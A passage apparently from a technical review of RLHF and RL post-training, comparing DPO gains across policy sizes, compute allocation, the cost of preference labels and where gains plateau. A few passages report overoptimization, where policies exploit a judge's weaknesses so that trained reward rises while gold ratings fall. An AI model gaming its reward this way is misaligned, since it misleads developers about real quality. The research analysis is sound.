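This comparison measures only the benefit of better data. The total gain from DPO on the best mixes, across all 12 benchmarks, was 4.1 points for the smaller policy and 3.6 for the larger. Subtracting the best mixes' advantage over UltraFeedback suggests that UltraFeedback added about 2.3 points to the smaller policy and 0.3 to the larger, though this is a rough estimate because some of the team's experiments started from older SFT checkpoints. A developer who had only UltraFeedback might have concluded that large policies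 gain almost nothing from DPO, but with the best mixes the larger policy gained nearly as much as the smaller one. Better data does not always help larger policies more, however. In the ByteDance study, better prompts and training order helped policies of 25 and 150 billion parameters about equally.

### Points gained or errors removed?

The choice of measure matters most when two policies start from different scores. Ettinger and colleagues report results for Olmo 3 chat models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, before and after DPO. If a model's score rises from $s$ to $s'$ percent, it gains $s'-s$ points and removes this share of its errors:

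$$\frac{s'-s}{100-s}$$

A third measure is the change in the odds, where a score of $s$% has odds of $s/(100-s)$. A score of 50% has odds of 1, and 80% has odds of 4.

| Benchmark | Policy | Before DPO | After DPO | Points gained | Errors removed | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 7 billion | 65.1 | 79.6 | 14.5 | 42% | 2.1 |
| MATH | 32 billion | 74.4 | 86.6 | 12.2 | 48% | 2.2 |
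| AIME 2024 | 7 billion | 6.7 | 23.5 | 16.8 | 18% | 4.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 32 billion | 12.7 | 35.2 | 22.5 | 26% | 3.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 7 billion | 21.8 | 43.3 | 21.5 | 27% | 2.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 32 billion | 42.2 | 69.7 | 27.5 | 48% | 3.2 |

On MATH, the smaller policy gained more points, but the larger one removed a larger share of its errors. On AIME 2024, the larger policy gained more points and removed a larger share of its errors, but the smaller one improved its odds more, and its score rose by a factor of 3.5, compared with 2.8 for the larger policy. On AlpacaEval, where an "error" is a loss to the baseline model, the larger policy improved more on all three measures.

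Points and shares of errors both have a built-in bias. Suppose that training makes right answers twice as likely relative to wrong ones, whatever the policy. This is what the solution to the KL-penalized objective predicts if right answers always earn the same amount more reward than wrong ones. The odds then double at every starting score, but the other two measures change:

| Starting score | Score after the odds double | Points gained | Errors removed |
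|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33.3% | 13.3 | 17% |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 | 33% |
| 80% | 88.9% | 8.9 | 44% |
| 95% | 97.4% | 2.4 | 49% |

When scores are above 50%, the same tilt gives a stronger policy fewer extra points but removes a larger share of its errors. Comparing shares of errors removed therefore overstates the stronger policy's relative gain, and comparing points understates it when scores are already high. Comparing odds avoids both problems in this simple case, but real benchmarks mix easy and hard problems, so the odds for the whole test may not change by the same factor as the odds for each problem. Measured by odds, the two Olmo policies improved by similar factors on MATH, and neither improved more on all three benchmarks.

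The larger chat model gained more from DPO on the wider set of results. Across the 16 non-safety benchmarks that the team used for both its chat and reasoning models, DPO added an average of 7.8 points to the 7-billion-parameter chat model and 11.1 to the 32-billion-parameter one. The larger model gained more points on 12 of the 16. The biggest difference was in programming, where LiveCodeBench scores rose by 14.2 points for the larger model and fell by 1.2 for the smaller.

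The reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, gained about as much from DPO at 7 billion parameters (2.2 points on average) as at 32 billion (2.1 points). On AIME 2024, the smaller model gained more points (5.0 against 2.5) and removed a larger share of its errors (16% against 9%). On AlpacaEval, the larger model gained more (9.5 points against 6.7). Repeated tests of the same model typically varied by about 0.5 points on AIME 2024 and 1.2 on AlpacaEval, so the AIME difference is unlikely to be measurement noise alone, though results could vary more between separate training runs.

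The feedback was similar at the two sizes but may not have been identical. Ettinger and colleagues released separate DPO datasets for the two reasoning models. They also tuned the number of pairs and the learning rate, so these may have differed too. The developers chose the final chat model based on its scores, the length of its answers and their own impressions.

### Larger policies can peak sooner

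Longer training can also change the comparison, if one policy starts to overoptimize before the other. In their story-writing experiments, Raychev and colleagues trained policies with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters against judges with 4 billion. With the answer-only judge, larger policies reached higher gold ratings. With the thinking judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy had the highest peak but reached it much earlier:

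| Policy size | Peak with the thinking judge |
|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Near the end of about 460 steps |
| 4 billion | Around step 320 |
| 8 billion | Around step 130 |

After its peak, the 4-billion-parameter policy's ratings from the judge used in training kept rising, while its gold rating fell from 803 at step 320 to 501 at step 460. The team suggests that the larger policy may have found the judge's weaknesses sooner, but did not test this. A developer who compared the policies only at the end of training would underestimate how much the larger one could gain.

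The type of judge also affected how much policy size helped. According to the team's fitted formula, doubling the policy's size was associated with a rating 176 points higher under answer-only judges and 119 points higher under thinking judges. From 4 to 8 billion parameters, the average rating of the five best checkpoints rose by 178 points with the answer-only judge, equivalent to winning 74% of comparisons against the smaller policy, and by about 76 points with the thinking judge, equivalent to winning 61%.

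These ratings measure how good each policy is after training, not how much it improved. An 8-billion-parameter model would probably write better stories than a 4-billion-parameter one even without this training, so the ratings do not show that larger policies gain more.

The early peak seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size hardly affects where gold reward peaks. But they measured the peak in KL divergence, while the peak in the story experiment is measured in training steps. A policy that moves away from its starting point faster can peak at the same divergence after fewer steps. The experiments also differ in algorithm, type of judge and task, any of which could explain the conflict.

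### Why a larger policy might gain less

A policy that already scores 95% on a benchmark can gain at most five points. This probably explains part of the small gain for Olmo 3's reasoning models, which scored about 95% on MATH before DPO. It explains the results of Hou and colleagues less well. Their 9-billion-parameter policy started at an average of 32.3% on the three benchmarks, so its gain of 4.4 points removed 6.5% of its errors. The 200-billion-parameter policy gained 1.9 points, and would have had to start at about 71% for that gain to remove the same share of its errors. It would have had to start at about 88% for the two gains to raise the odds of a correct answer by the same factor.

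The paper doesn't give the larger policy's starting scores, but 71% seems unlikely. In tests by Lambert and colleagues, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 68.8% on MATH, and the small GLM4 policy scored much lower on GPQA and LiveCodeBench than on MATH. The shrinking gain was therefore probably real rather than a result of measuring in points.

**A reward model too weak for the policy.** As a policy improves, its mistakes may become too subtle for a fixed reward model to notice. The POLAR experiments by Dou and colleagues give some support for this, because they trained Qwen2.5 policies of two sizes against the same reward models:

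| Reward model | Gain for the 7-billion policy | Gain for the 32-billion policy |
|---|---|---|
| WorldPM, 72 billion | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| POLAR, 1.8 billion | 5.4 | 4.1 |
| POLAR, 7 billion | 5.9 | 6.0 |

The larger policy gained less than the smaller one with the two reward models that gave smaller gains overall, but it gained as much with the best one. The best reward model was much smaller than WorldPM, which may help explain why a 200-billion-parameter reward model did not prevent the decline in the GLM4 study. That study trained all its reward models on the same kinds of data, and a larger reward model can still miss errors that do not show up in the labels.

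Training with a verifier, which checks answers directly, can also show whether a policy has more to gain. DPO lowered the MATH score of the 405-billion-parameter Tülu 3 policy from 63.4 to 59.9. Lambert and colleagues then trained the policy with a verifier, and its score rose to 67.3, so it had room to improve at mathematics even though DPO had lowered its score. Verifier training added only 1.7 points at 8 billion parameters and 0.7 at 70 billion.

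Olmo 3's final training stage, which also relied heavily on verifiers, raised the smaller chat model's AIME 2024 score by 20.8 points and the larger model's by 32.6. But the larger model could write answers of up to 16,000 tokens during this training, twice the smaller model's limit, and longer answers tend to help on this test.

DPO on stored pairs may teach a strong policy little, or even teach it to write worse answers, when the winning answers are worse than its own. Lambert and colleagues offer this explanation for UltraFeedback's weak results at 70 billion parameters, and the Olmo 3 results are consistent with it. Qwen3 32B wrote the winning answers in Olmo 3's main set of pairs. Without its thinking mode, it scored 27.9% on AIME 2024, against 12.7% for the larger Olmo chat model before DPO. The larger reasoning model started much closer to Qwen3 32B with thinking on (73.5% against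 80.8%), and gained far less from DPO than the chat model did.

The delta learning experiments showed that a policy can still learn from winning answers worse than its own if the losing answers are even worse. After DPO, the larger chat model scored 35.2%, higher than the model that wrote its winning answers. The quality of the winning answers therefore does not strictly limit how good a policy can become, but it may affect how much the policy gains before training starts to do harm.

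**Settings tuned on smaller policies.** Developers usually run most of their experiments on a small policy because it takes less compute. The settings they choose this way can work poorly for a large policy. The next table shows average scores for the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 policy with two data mixes and two learning rates.

| Preference data | Learning rate of 0.0000005 | Learning rate of 0.0000002 |
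|---|---|---|
| An earlier mix | 72.7 | 71.2 |
| The best mix | 71.1 | 74.4 |

The team used the higher rate for the 8-billion-parameter policy. With the best mix, keeping this rate would have lowered the larger policy's score by 3.2 points, almost as much as it gained from DPO in the final recipe. It would also have made the earlier mix look better than the best one. The team lowered the rate at 70 billion parameters because this is common practice for larger models.

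Poorly matched settings could therefore produce smaller gains even if the larger policy could learn just as much from the feedback. This could explain the result from Hou and colleagues, who kept the training strategy fixed and ran most of their experiments at 9 billion parameters. It could also explain the early peak in the story experiments, which used one learning rate for every policy size. A rate that suits a 0.6-billion-parameter policy may push an 8-billion-parameter policy past its best point too quickly.

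### An experiment that could separate the causes

No experiment has varied these four factors independently. A suitable one would use DPO to train policies of at least three sizes from the same model family, with the same mathematics problems as prompts. With mathematics, researchers could compare a learned reward model with a program that checks answers. They would first run the ordinary recipe at every size and then change one part at a time.

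| Possible cause | Change to make | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Less room on the benchmark | Score each policy on problems that it solves equally often before training | Gains become equal without retraining |
| Weak reward model | Label the same pairs with the answer checker | The larger policies catch up |
| Weak answers in the data | Replace the stored answers with each policy's own, labeled by the same reward model | The larger policies catch up |
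| Settings tuned at small scale | Tune the learning rate, $\beta$ and training length at every size | The larger policies catch up |

The causes can also interact, as the best learning rate for Tülu 3 depended on the data, so it would be better to test every combination of the three training changes. That makes eight versions per policy size, or 24 for three sizes, and each would have to be trained several times to measure how much results vary between runs. Comparing policies on equally difficult problems needs no extra training, but researchers would have to select the problems using one set of attempts and measure the starting score on another. Otherwise, they would select some problems because a policy had solved or failed them by luck, and its starting score would be wrong.

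Saving checkpoints throughout each run would show whether a larger policy gains less at its peak or only passes its peak sooner. The researchers should also record how much each starting policy's answers vary in quality. If the gap remained after all four changes and the larger policies' answers varied less in quality, that would support the explanation based on $\sigma$.

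## How should a fixed training budget be divided?

Developers who have chosen a policy and a reward model still have to decide how to spend their computing time. In online RLHF, most of that time goes on writing responses, scoring them and training on them, so the total number of responses is a simple measure of the budget:

$$C = B \times n \times S$$

Here $B$ is the number of prompts per step, $n$ the number of responses per prompt, and $S$ the number of updates. With $B = 128$, $n = 16$ and $S = 1{,}560$, the policy generates about 3.2 million responses.

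With more prompts per step, each update reflects a wider range of tasks. More responses per prompt make the comparison among answers less noisy. The error in a GRPO group's average is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of responses, so 16 responses give half the error of four. More updates let the policy generate new responses using what it has just learned, and then learn from the results.

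The formula leaves out the compute used to score responses. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard estimates of about 2 operations per parameter per token to run a model and about 6 to train it. Each response token then takes about $8N + 2R$ operations for a policy with $N$ parameters and a reward model with $R$, ignoring the reference model and PPO's value network. Scoring takes 20% of the total if the two models are the same size. It took under 1% for the largest InstructGPT policy, but would take 72% for a 7-billion-parameter policy with a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

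Reward models that compare two answers at a time can use much more compute than those that score each answer separately. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes RLHF with 128 prompts per step and 16 responses to each. Judging every pair would take 120 comparisons per prompt, or 15,360 per step for 2,048 responses.

### From 1 to 16 responses per prompt

Hou and colleagues trained their 9-billion-parameter policy with PPO on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 responses per prompt. Most benchmark scores rose with the number of responses, but the largest improvements usually came between 1 and 4. Gains slowed from 8 to 16, especially on MATH and LiveCodeBench. Going from 4 to 16 responses raised the average over five benchmarks by 0.1 to 1.1 points, depending on the algorithm and reward model. MMLU scores showed no consistent trend, and the AlignBench chat score fell markedly at 16.

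Training also produced much smaller gains than best-of-N on the four reasoning benchmarks, but best-of-16 generates 16 responses for every question, while a trained policy generates only one.

The runs used different amounts of compute because the batch grew with the number of responses. By the estimate above, switching to the 32-billion-parameter reward model at four responses raised compute by about half and the PPO average by 1.2 points. Keeping the smaller reward model and using 16 responses quadrupled compute and raised the average by 0.7 points.

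Part of the early gain from sampling more responses could come from reward normalization. Hou and colleagues normalized rewards within each prompt's group of responses, which is impossible with one response, so the single-response runs must have handled rewards differently. The team recommends 4 or 8 responses per prompt.

### Larger budgets favor more responses

In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared ways of dividing the same number of responses. They used about 120,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics problems, and a program marked each answer right or wrong. They tried 32 to 1,024 prompts per step and 8 to 2,048 responses per prompt. They raised the learning rate with the square root of the number of responses per step, because models trained with large batches learned more slowly at a constant rate. If Hou's team did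 not adjust their learning rate, their 16-response runs may have performed worse than they could have.

For each number of responses per prompt, the researchers fitted a curve of validation score against compute, then found which curve was highest at each budget. Scores rose quickly and leveled off early when there were few responses per prompt, but kept rising for longer when there were more. The best number of responses therefore increased with the budget, until it leveled off.

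| | Easier problems | Harder problems |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate before training | 30% to 60% | 0% to 6% |
| Training problems | 6,000 | 5,000 |
| Best number of responses at large budgets | About 512 | Lower (512 gave worse final scores) |
| Main benefit of more responses | Solving a problem on all four attempts | Solving it on at least one of four |
| Effect on score of varying responses per prompt | 9.2% | 3.1% |
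| Effect on score of varying prompts per step | 1.9% | 2.2% |

With a fixed budget, sampling fewer responses per problem leaves compute for more updates on the problems that the policy has begun to solve. Sampling more makes it likelier that a hard problem gets a correct response, but it also uses a lot of compute on problems that the policy never solves.

When hardware fixed the number of responses per step, short runs on the easier problems did better with more prompts, and long runs did better with more responses per prompt. The pattern was irregular for the harder problems. The best number of responses per prompt also depended on the size of the dataset. With only 500 training problems, it stopped rising at 256, and 512 led to overfitting.

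Tan and colleagues found a similar shift in a smaller test. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems with 4, 8, 16 or 32 responses per problem. For a given number of problems, 32 responses worked best, but for a given amount of compute, fewer responses per problem worked better at low budgets and more worked better at high ones.

### Why not simply train for longer?

Theory suggests spending the budget on updates or prompts instead. For a simplified policy that learns a single problem, Cheng and colleagues give a limit on the remaining error of the form

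$$\frac{a}{nS} + \frac{b}{S}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants and $b$ is much smaller. Doubling the responses or the updates halves the first term, but only more updates reduce the second. Updates should therefore be at least as useful as responses.

The researchers attribute the opposite result in their experiments to interference, where an update that helps with one problem can harm performance on another. They compared runs with 8 and 128 responses per problem at equal compute. With 8, the policy almost never solved some of the easier problems by the end of training, though it had solved all of them at least 30% of the time beforehand. With 128, progress was more even across problems.

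*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives a result that favors new prompts even more strongly. If every response takes the same compute, its upper bound on sampling error is lowest with one response per prompt. If reading a prompt takes a lot of compute, the best number of responses per prompt grows with the two-thirds power of the ratio between the compute for reading the prompt and the compute for writing a response, so an eightfold increase in that ratio raises the number fourfold. However, this calculation minimizes a worst-case error, and GRPO needs at least two responses per prompt because it compares them with each other.

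A less noisy group average does not explain the benefit of large groups either. Cheng and colleagues compared three runs with 128 problems per step. One used 256 responses to each problem, another used 64, and the third generated 256 to calculate the average but trained on a random 64 of them. The third run did about as well as the second and worse than the first, so the better average added almost nothing. The researchers conclude that large groups help mainly through wider exploration. But the first run also trained on four times as many responses per step as the third, so the experiment can't separate exploration from the benefit of training on more responses at once.

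### Model size, updates and feedback

In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) included model size and the compute used for feedback in the budget. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics with GRPO, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and freezes the rest. Every run used two responses per prompt. At three compute budgets, they varied the number of updates and the number of added parameters. In a further 135 planned runs with the 3-billion-parameter model, they compared four rewards calculated without a large scoring model and one from a 7-billion-parameter model that scored each reasoning step.

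Larger policies get fewer updates from the same budget. In one setting, the budget covered 100 updates at 1.5 billion parameters, 50 at 3 billion and 21 at 7 billion. Wilhelm and Kao found no single best division, because the best run depended on the model, the reward and the test. Tan and colleagues saw a similar trade-off at larger sizes. At equal compute, a 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of a 72-billion-parameter one early on because it could make more updates.

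In the study's best runs, policy updates used about 72% of the compute with simple rule-based rewards and 44% with the 7-billion-parameter scorer. This difference comes almost entirely from how the study counts compute. Under the standard compute estimates and the study's adjustment for LoRA, updates to a 3-billion-parameter policy use about 72% of the compute without the scorer and 43% with it, regardless of the quality of the results. Changing the size of the LoRA addition moves these shares by less than a percentage point. The shares therefore reflect how much compute the scorer uses and give no reason to aim for either one.

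The effect on performance was also hard to detect. When Wilhelm and Kao tried to predict reward from the update share in the runs with three model sizes, guessing the average reward gave the smallest error. On 500 test problems, the best runs with the five rewards scored between 69.8% and 71.4%, a difference that chance could easily produce.

### Dividing two million responses

The table shows four ways to divide a budget of 2,048,000 responses. The last column gives the number of groups that would contain both right and wrong answers if the policy solved every problem 5% of the time throughout training.

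| Prompts per step | Responses per prompt | Updates | Prompts used, with repeats | Groups with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 4 | 4,000 | 512,000 | 95,000 |
| 128 | 16 | 1,000 | 128,000 | 72,000 |
| 32 | 64 | 1,000 | 32,000 | 31,000 |
| 32 | 512 | 125 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

The first plan has by far the most groups with mixed results, which are the only groups GRPO can learn from here. But with 6,000 training problems, it would use each one about 85 times, while the last plan would not use them all even once. The first plan gives the policy many small, noisy updates on the same problems, while the last gives it too few updates to build on what it learns. For a checkable task, Cheng and colleagues would choose the number of responses from short trial runs, use the fewest prompts per step that keep training stable, and put the rest of the budget into more updates.

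Both allocation studies used mathematics with mainly checkable answers, so their results may not hold for preference rewards. Learned reward models seldom give two responses the same score, so training does not need large groups of responses to find a rare success. Overrated answers in large groups could explain why AlignBench scores fell at 16 responses per prompt. Many RLHF runs with learned rewards peaked within 1,000 steps, so 4,000 updates could reduce quality. For a preference reward, a sensible starting point would be 128 prompts, 8 responses per prompt and at most 2,000 updates, with regular tests by a separate judge. If quality peaks at step 800, the developer can stop and use the remaining 60% of the budget for better feedback.

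### What a preference label costs

Human labels cost about 100 times as much as labels from a language model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives typical prices as of 2026. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) calculates the cost of both kinds of label for an experiment published in November.

| Source | Kind of label | Cost per comparison |
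|---|---|---|
| *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026 prices | Human | About $1 to over $10 |
| *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026 prices | Language model | Under $0.01 |
| Banerjee and colleagues, November 2026 | Human | $1.30 |
| Banerjee and colleagues, November 2026 | Language model, conversations | $0.0102 |
| Banerjee and colleagues, November 2026 | Language model, summaries | $0.0194 |
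| Liu and colleagues, July 2025 | Human | $0.10 to $0.70 |

The $1.30 figure is an estimate based on what Anthropic paid crowdworkers for a dataset in 2022. The language-model figures include writing the prompts and answers, but judging accounts for about 99% of the cost because the judge voted 32 times on each pair. With one vote, a conversation pair would cost about $0.0005.

The price of a human label depends mostly on how long it takes. Liu's annotators spent between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each pair. Annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) took 419 seconds per pair on deliberately difficult requests with long answers, which would cost $2.33 at an assumed wage of $20 an hour. When they also marked the passages they liked and disliked, they took only 9% longer and produced about ten training pairs instead of one, though most of these were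 synthetic. Buying labels in bulk is expensive. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, delivered over six weeks, as a small one.

Banerjee and colleagues compared human and synthetic preference labels at equal cost by training three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters using SFT and then DPO. For $1,000, they could use 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 synthetic ones. Synthetic data did at least as well as human data at every budget up to $1,000, and most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars. With $13,000 of human comparisons from HelpSteer3, two of the three models beat their best synthetic result on helpfulness, but human data never matched synthetic data on summaries. Part of the difference at budgets up to $1,000 may come from training length, since 769 pairs allowed only about 96 DPO updates and 98,000 allowed over 12,000. Using a language model as the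 judge could also have favored synthetic data.

### More labels or more sampling?

Sampling responses costs much less than collecting comparisons. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that renting an H100, a common AI chip, cost $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. If the policy and reward model have 9 billion parameters each, responses average 1,000 tokens, and the chip performs $10^{14}$ operations per second (about a tenth of its peak), the two million responses in the example would take 512 GPU-hours. At $2.74 an hour, they would cost about $1,400, or $0.0007 each. One human comparison at $1.30 costs as much as 1,900 responses, and one synthetic comparison as much as 15.

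Raising the number of responses from 4 to 16 on 200,000 prompts would add 2.4 million responses, at a cost of about $1,640. The same money would buy about 1,260 human comparisons or 161,000 synthetic ones. If the gain grows as $\sqrt{\log M}$ with the number of comparisons $M$, the effect depends on how many the developer already has:

| Existing comparisons | Increase in gain from 1,260 human ones | Increase in gain from 161,000 synthetic ones |
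|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3.2% | 26% |
| 200,000 | 0.03% | 2.4% |

These figures assume that both kinds of label are equally informative, and they measure gold reward, so they can't be compared directly with the 0.1 to 1.1 benchmark points that Hou's team gained from extra responses. They still suggest that a team with a large dataset gets little from buying a few more human labels at random. But extra sampling adds no information about what people prefer and can't correct the reward model's errors.

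Human labels can be worth more if they guide the cheaper ones. Liu and colleagues had people fully check fewer than 500,000 pairs, about 2% of their final dataset, and attribute most of the improvement in their reward models to this work. At their prices, 500,000 pairs would cost between $50,000 and $350,000. Banerjee and colleagues had less success simply mixing the two kinds. When they divided $13,000 between human and synthetic summaries, the Llama model's win rate was 52% to 56%, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for the best synthetic data.

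## Do gains also level off when answers can be checked automatically?

Gains often last longer when a verifier marks each answer right or wrong, but they still level off eventually. In the ByteDance study, scores on tasks with a verifier improved throughout the run, though the other rewards were used on different tasks, which may also explain the difference. Inaccurate reward models may therefore contribute to the plateau in RLHF, but they can't be its only cause.

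### An S-shaped curve

The largest public study of this question used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained mainly an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 mathematics problems, going through them repeatedly. A program checked the answers. Every 100 steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 1,000 held-out problems from the same collection. The team fitted the pass rate $R$ to the compute $C$, measured in GPU-hours:

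$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the pass rate before training, and $A$ is the ceiling, the pass rate that the model would approach with unlimited compute. Efficiency is described by $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$, the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$, which sets how steeply the curve rises. Lowering $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ doesn't change the ceiling.

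The share of the total gain achieved at compute $C$ equals $\sigma(B\log(C/C_{\mathrm{mid}}))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. This share follows an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of compute, rising slowly at first, then almost linearly, and finally leveling off.

The longest run lasted 7,400 steps and 100,000 GPU-hours. The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely matched the rest of the run. For a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, a curve fitted to 16,000 GPU-hours held up to 45,000. The fitted constants for the longest run ($A$ = 0.645, $B$ = 1.70, $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ = 10,909) imply this progress:

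| GPU-hours | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|
| 12,500 | 56% |
| 25,000 | 80% |
| 50,000 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 98% |

The second 50,000 GPU-hours added about 5% of the total gain, or at most three percentage points, so that half of the run would look like a plateau on its own.

The estimated ceiling depends on which formula is used. A power law fitted to the same first half of the run gave a ceiling of 100%, but the run leveled off near 65%.

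### What moved the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues repeated the fit with different training settings. Three identical runs gave ceilings within about two points of each other, so smaller differences between settings mean little.

| Setup | Ceiling | Compute to reach half the gain (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, 8 billion parameters | 61.0% | 2,542 |
| Responses of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 64.5% | 11,272 |
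| 2,048 responses per update instead of 768 | 64.5% | 10,909 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.0% | 4,242 |

Settings with higher ceilings can look worse early on. By 10,000 GPU-hours, the standard recipe had made 93% of its total gain, while the large-batch version had made 46% of its own. The same model improved more on the same problems with larger batches, so the standard recipe's plateau was not the limit of what the model could learn from them.

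In an early version of the recipe, numerical precision mattered even more. The software that writes responses and the software that trains the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same word. Using higher precision in the model's last layer reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Replacing *DAPO*'s loss with either of two newer ones also raised the ceiling considerably. Yet when the team reversed one choice at a time in the finished recipe, including these two, most ceilings stayed within two points, because the improvements partly substitute for one another.

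These experiments also support the idea that gains level off because prompts stop being useful. Ignoring problems on which every response got the same reward raised the ceiling of the early recipe, as did dropping problems once the policy solved them 90% of the time. Loss of variety explains less here, since the runs with 768 and 2,048 responses per update lost entropy at nearly the same rate per step but performed very differently.

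### Flat benchmarks with a correct reward

In the GLM4 experiment, the reward kept rising while benchmark scores stayed flat, suggesting a faulty reward model. Khatri and colleagues saw a similar pattern with a verifier when they trained with small batches. Benchmark scores stopped improving early, while the pass rate on held-out problems from the training dataset kept rising. A policy can get better at its training tasks without improving elsewhere, even when the reward is correct, so the GLM4 result is weaker evidence of a faulty reward model than it first appears.

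Training with a verifier can also go on too long. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose tools check proofs that a program is correct. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581 at step 430, and the run then showed signs of overoptimization.

The choice of problems may affect when gains level off. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. They fitted an S-curve and a straight line in log compute to the first 200 steps, and the two matched those steps about equally well. They then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The mathematics run stayed closer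 to the straight line, while the mixed run leveled off as the S-curve predicted. With one run of each kind, the difference could be chance, but it shows that the early part of a run may not be enough to predict its ceiling.

### Pretraining loss predicts the result

Part of the ceiling may come from pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with chess, which models with millions of parameters can learn to play reasonably well. The researchers pretrained models on human games, used SFT to teach them to write out possible continuations before moving, then trained them on puzzles with GRPO. The reward was 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise. The main experiment covered 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, using models with 20 to 680 million parameters.

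The team summarized the results as

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C_{\mathrm{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $R$ is the share of puzzles solved in one attempt, $L$ is the pretraining loss (how poorly the model predicts moves in held-out games), $N$ is the number of parameters, $T$ is the number of pretraining tokens, $C_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and $C_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed reference amount. The function $f$ gives the score at the reference amount, and $g$ gives the gain from each tenfold increase in compute.

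Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between loss and score strengthened from −0.93 to −0.99 with more reinforcement learning. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster, with a correlation of 0.84 between the gain per tenfold increase in reinforcement learning and the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens, $T$. The same pattern appeared when the team trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, starting from 14 checkpoints pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens.

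Most of the chess runs were too short to reach a plateau, so they are stronger evidence that pretraining affects the rate of progress than that it sets a limit. Only the 20-million-parameter runs allowed a reliable S-curve fit, and their ceilings also varied with pretraining loss. Reinforcement learning did more than strengthen moves the models already favored. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, though it also reinforced wrong moves. For the larger models, the share of puzzles solved at least once in 16 attempts hardly rose.

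The chess results also differ from those of the GLM4 study on policy size. Among models pretrained on the same number of tokens, larger ones improved slightly faster, except on easy puzzles, where strong models had little room left to improve.

### The best model size for a budget

Games offer another test without a learned reward model, because the game itself supplies the reward. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small game-playing networks, not language models, on a shooting game called Starpilot and a survival game called Craftax. They tried several network sizes at each compute budget, and the best size grew roughly as $C^{0.44}$ in Starpilot and $C^{0.43}$ in Craftax, where $C$ is total training compute. These exponents imply that with ten times the compute, the best network is about 2.7 times as large and trains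 on about 3.7 times as much play.

The team measured performance by comparing pairs of agents on the same game levels and converting the results to Elo ratings. For each tenfold increase in compute, ratings rose by about 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. The next table shows how well scaling laws fitted to smaller runs predicted the results of larger ones.

| Prediction | Starpilot | Craftax |
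|---|---|---|
| Best model size at 10 times the compute | 31% too large | 3% too large |
| Elo rating at 10 times the compute | 41 points too high | 45 points too low |
| Elo rating at 100 times the compute | 80 points too high | 81 points too high |

The errors in predicted size did little harm, since agents of the predicted sizes performed almost as well as those of the best sizes. At 100 times the compute, the team trained only the predicted size, so we don't know whether another size would have done better. Between 10 and 100 times the compute, agents of the predicted size gained 210 points in Starpilot and 123 in Craftax, less than the laws implied. Progress may have begun to slow, or the predicted sizes may no longer have been close to the best.

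The choice of measure affects whether a plateau appears, because accuracy can't exceed 100% while an Elo rating has no maximum. In both games, the average game score was much harder to extrapolate than Elo.

In Craftax, a larger network did better than a smaller one at a very small budget, worse at three times that budget, and better again at ten times. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the agents were replacing their skill at fighting with skill at finding the dungeon, so extra capacity didn't help for a while. Comparing two policy sizes at a single budget can therefore be misleading.

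### Changing only the reward

The studies above include no comparable runs with a learned reward. To isolate the effect of reward errors, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) added errors to an exact verifier while keeping the task and policy fixed. They trained models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters on decimal arithmetic. Without the added errors, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%.

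| Error added to the verifier | Result |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Slower progress, similar final accuracy |
| Rejecting correct answers in a common format | Slower progress, similar final accuracy |
| Accepting answers close to the right one | Plateau |
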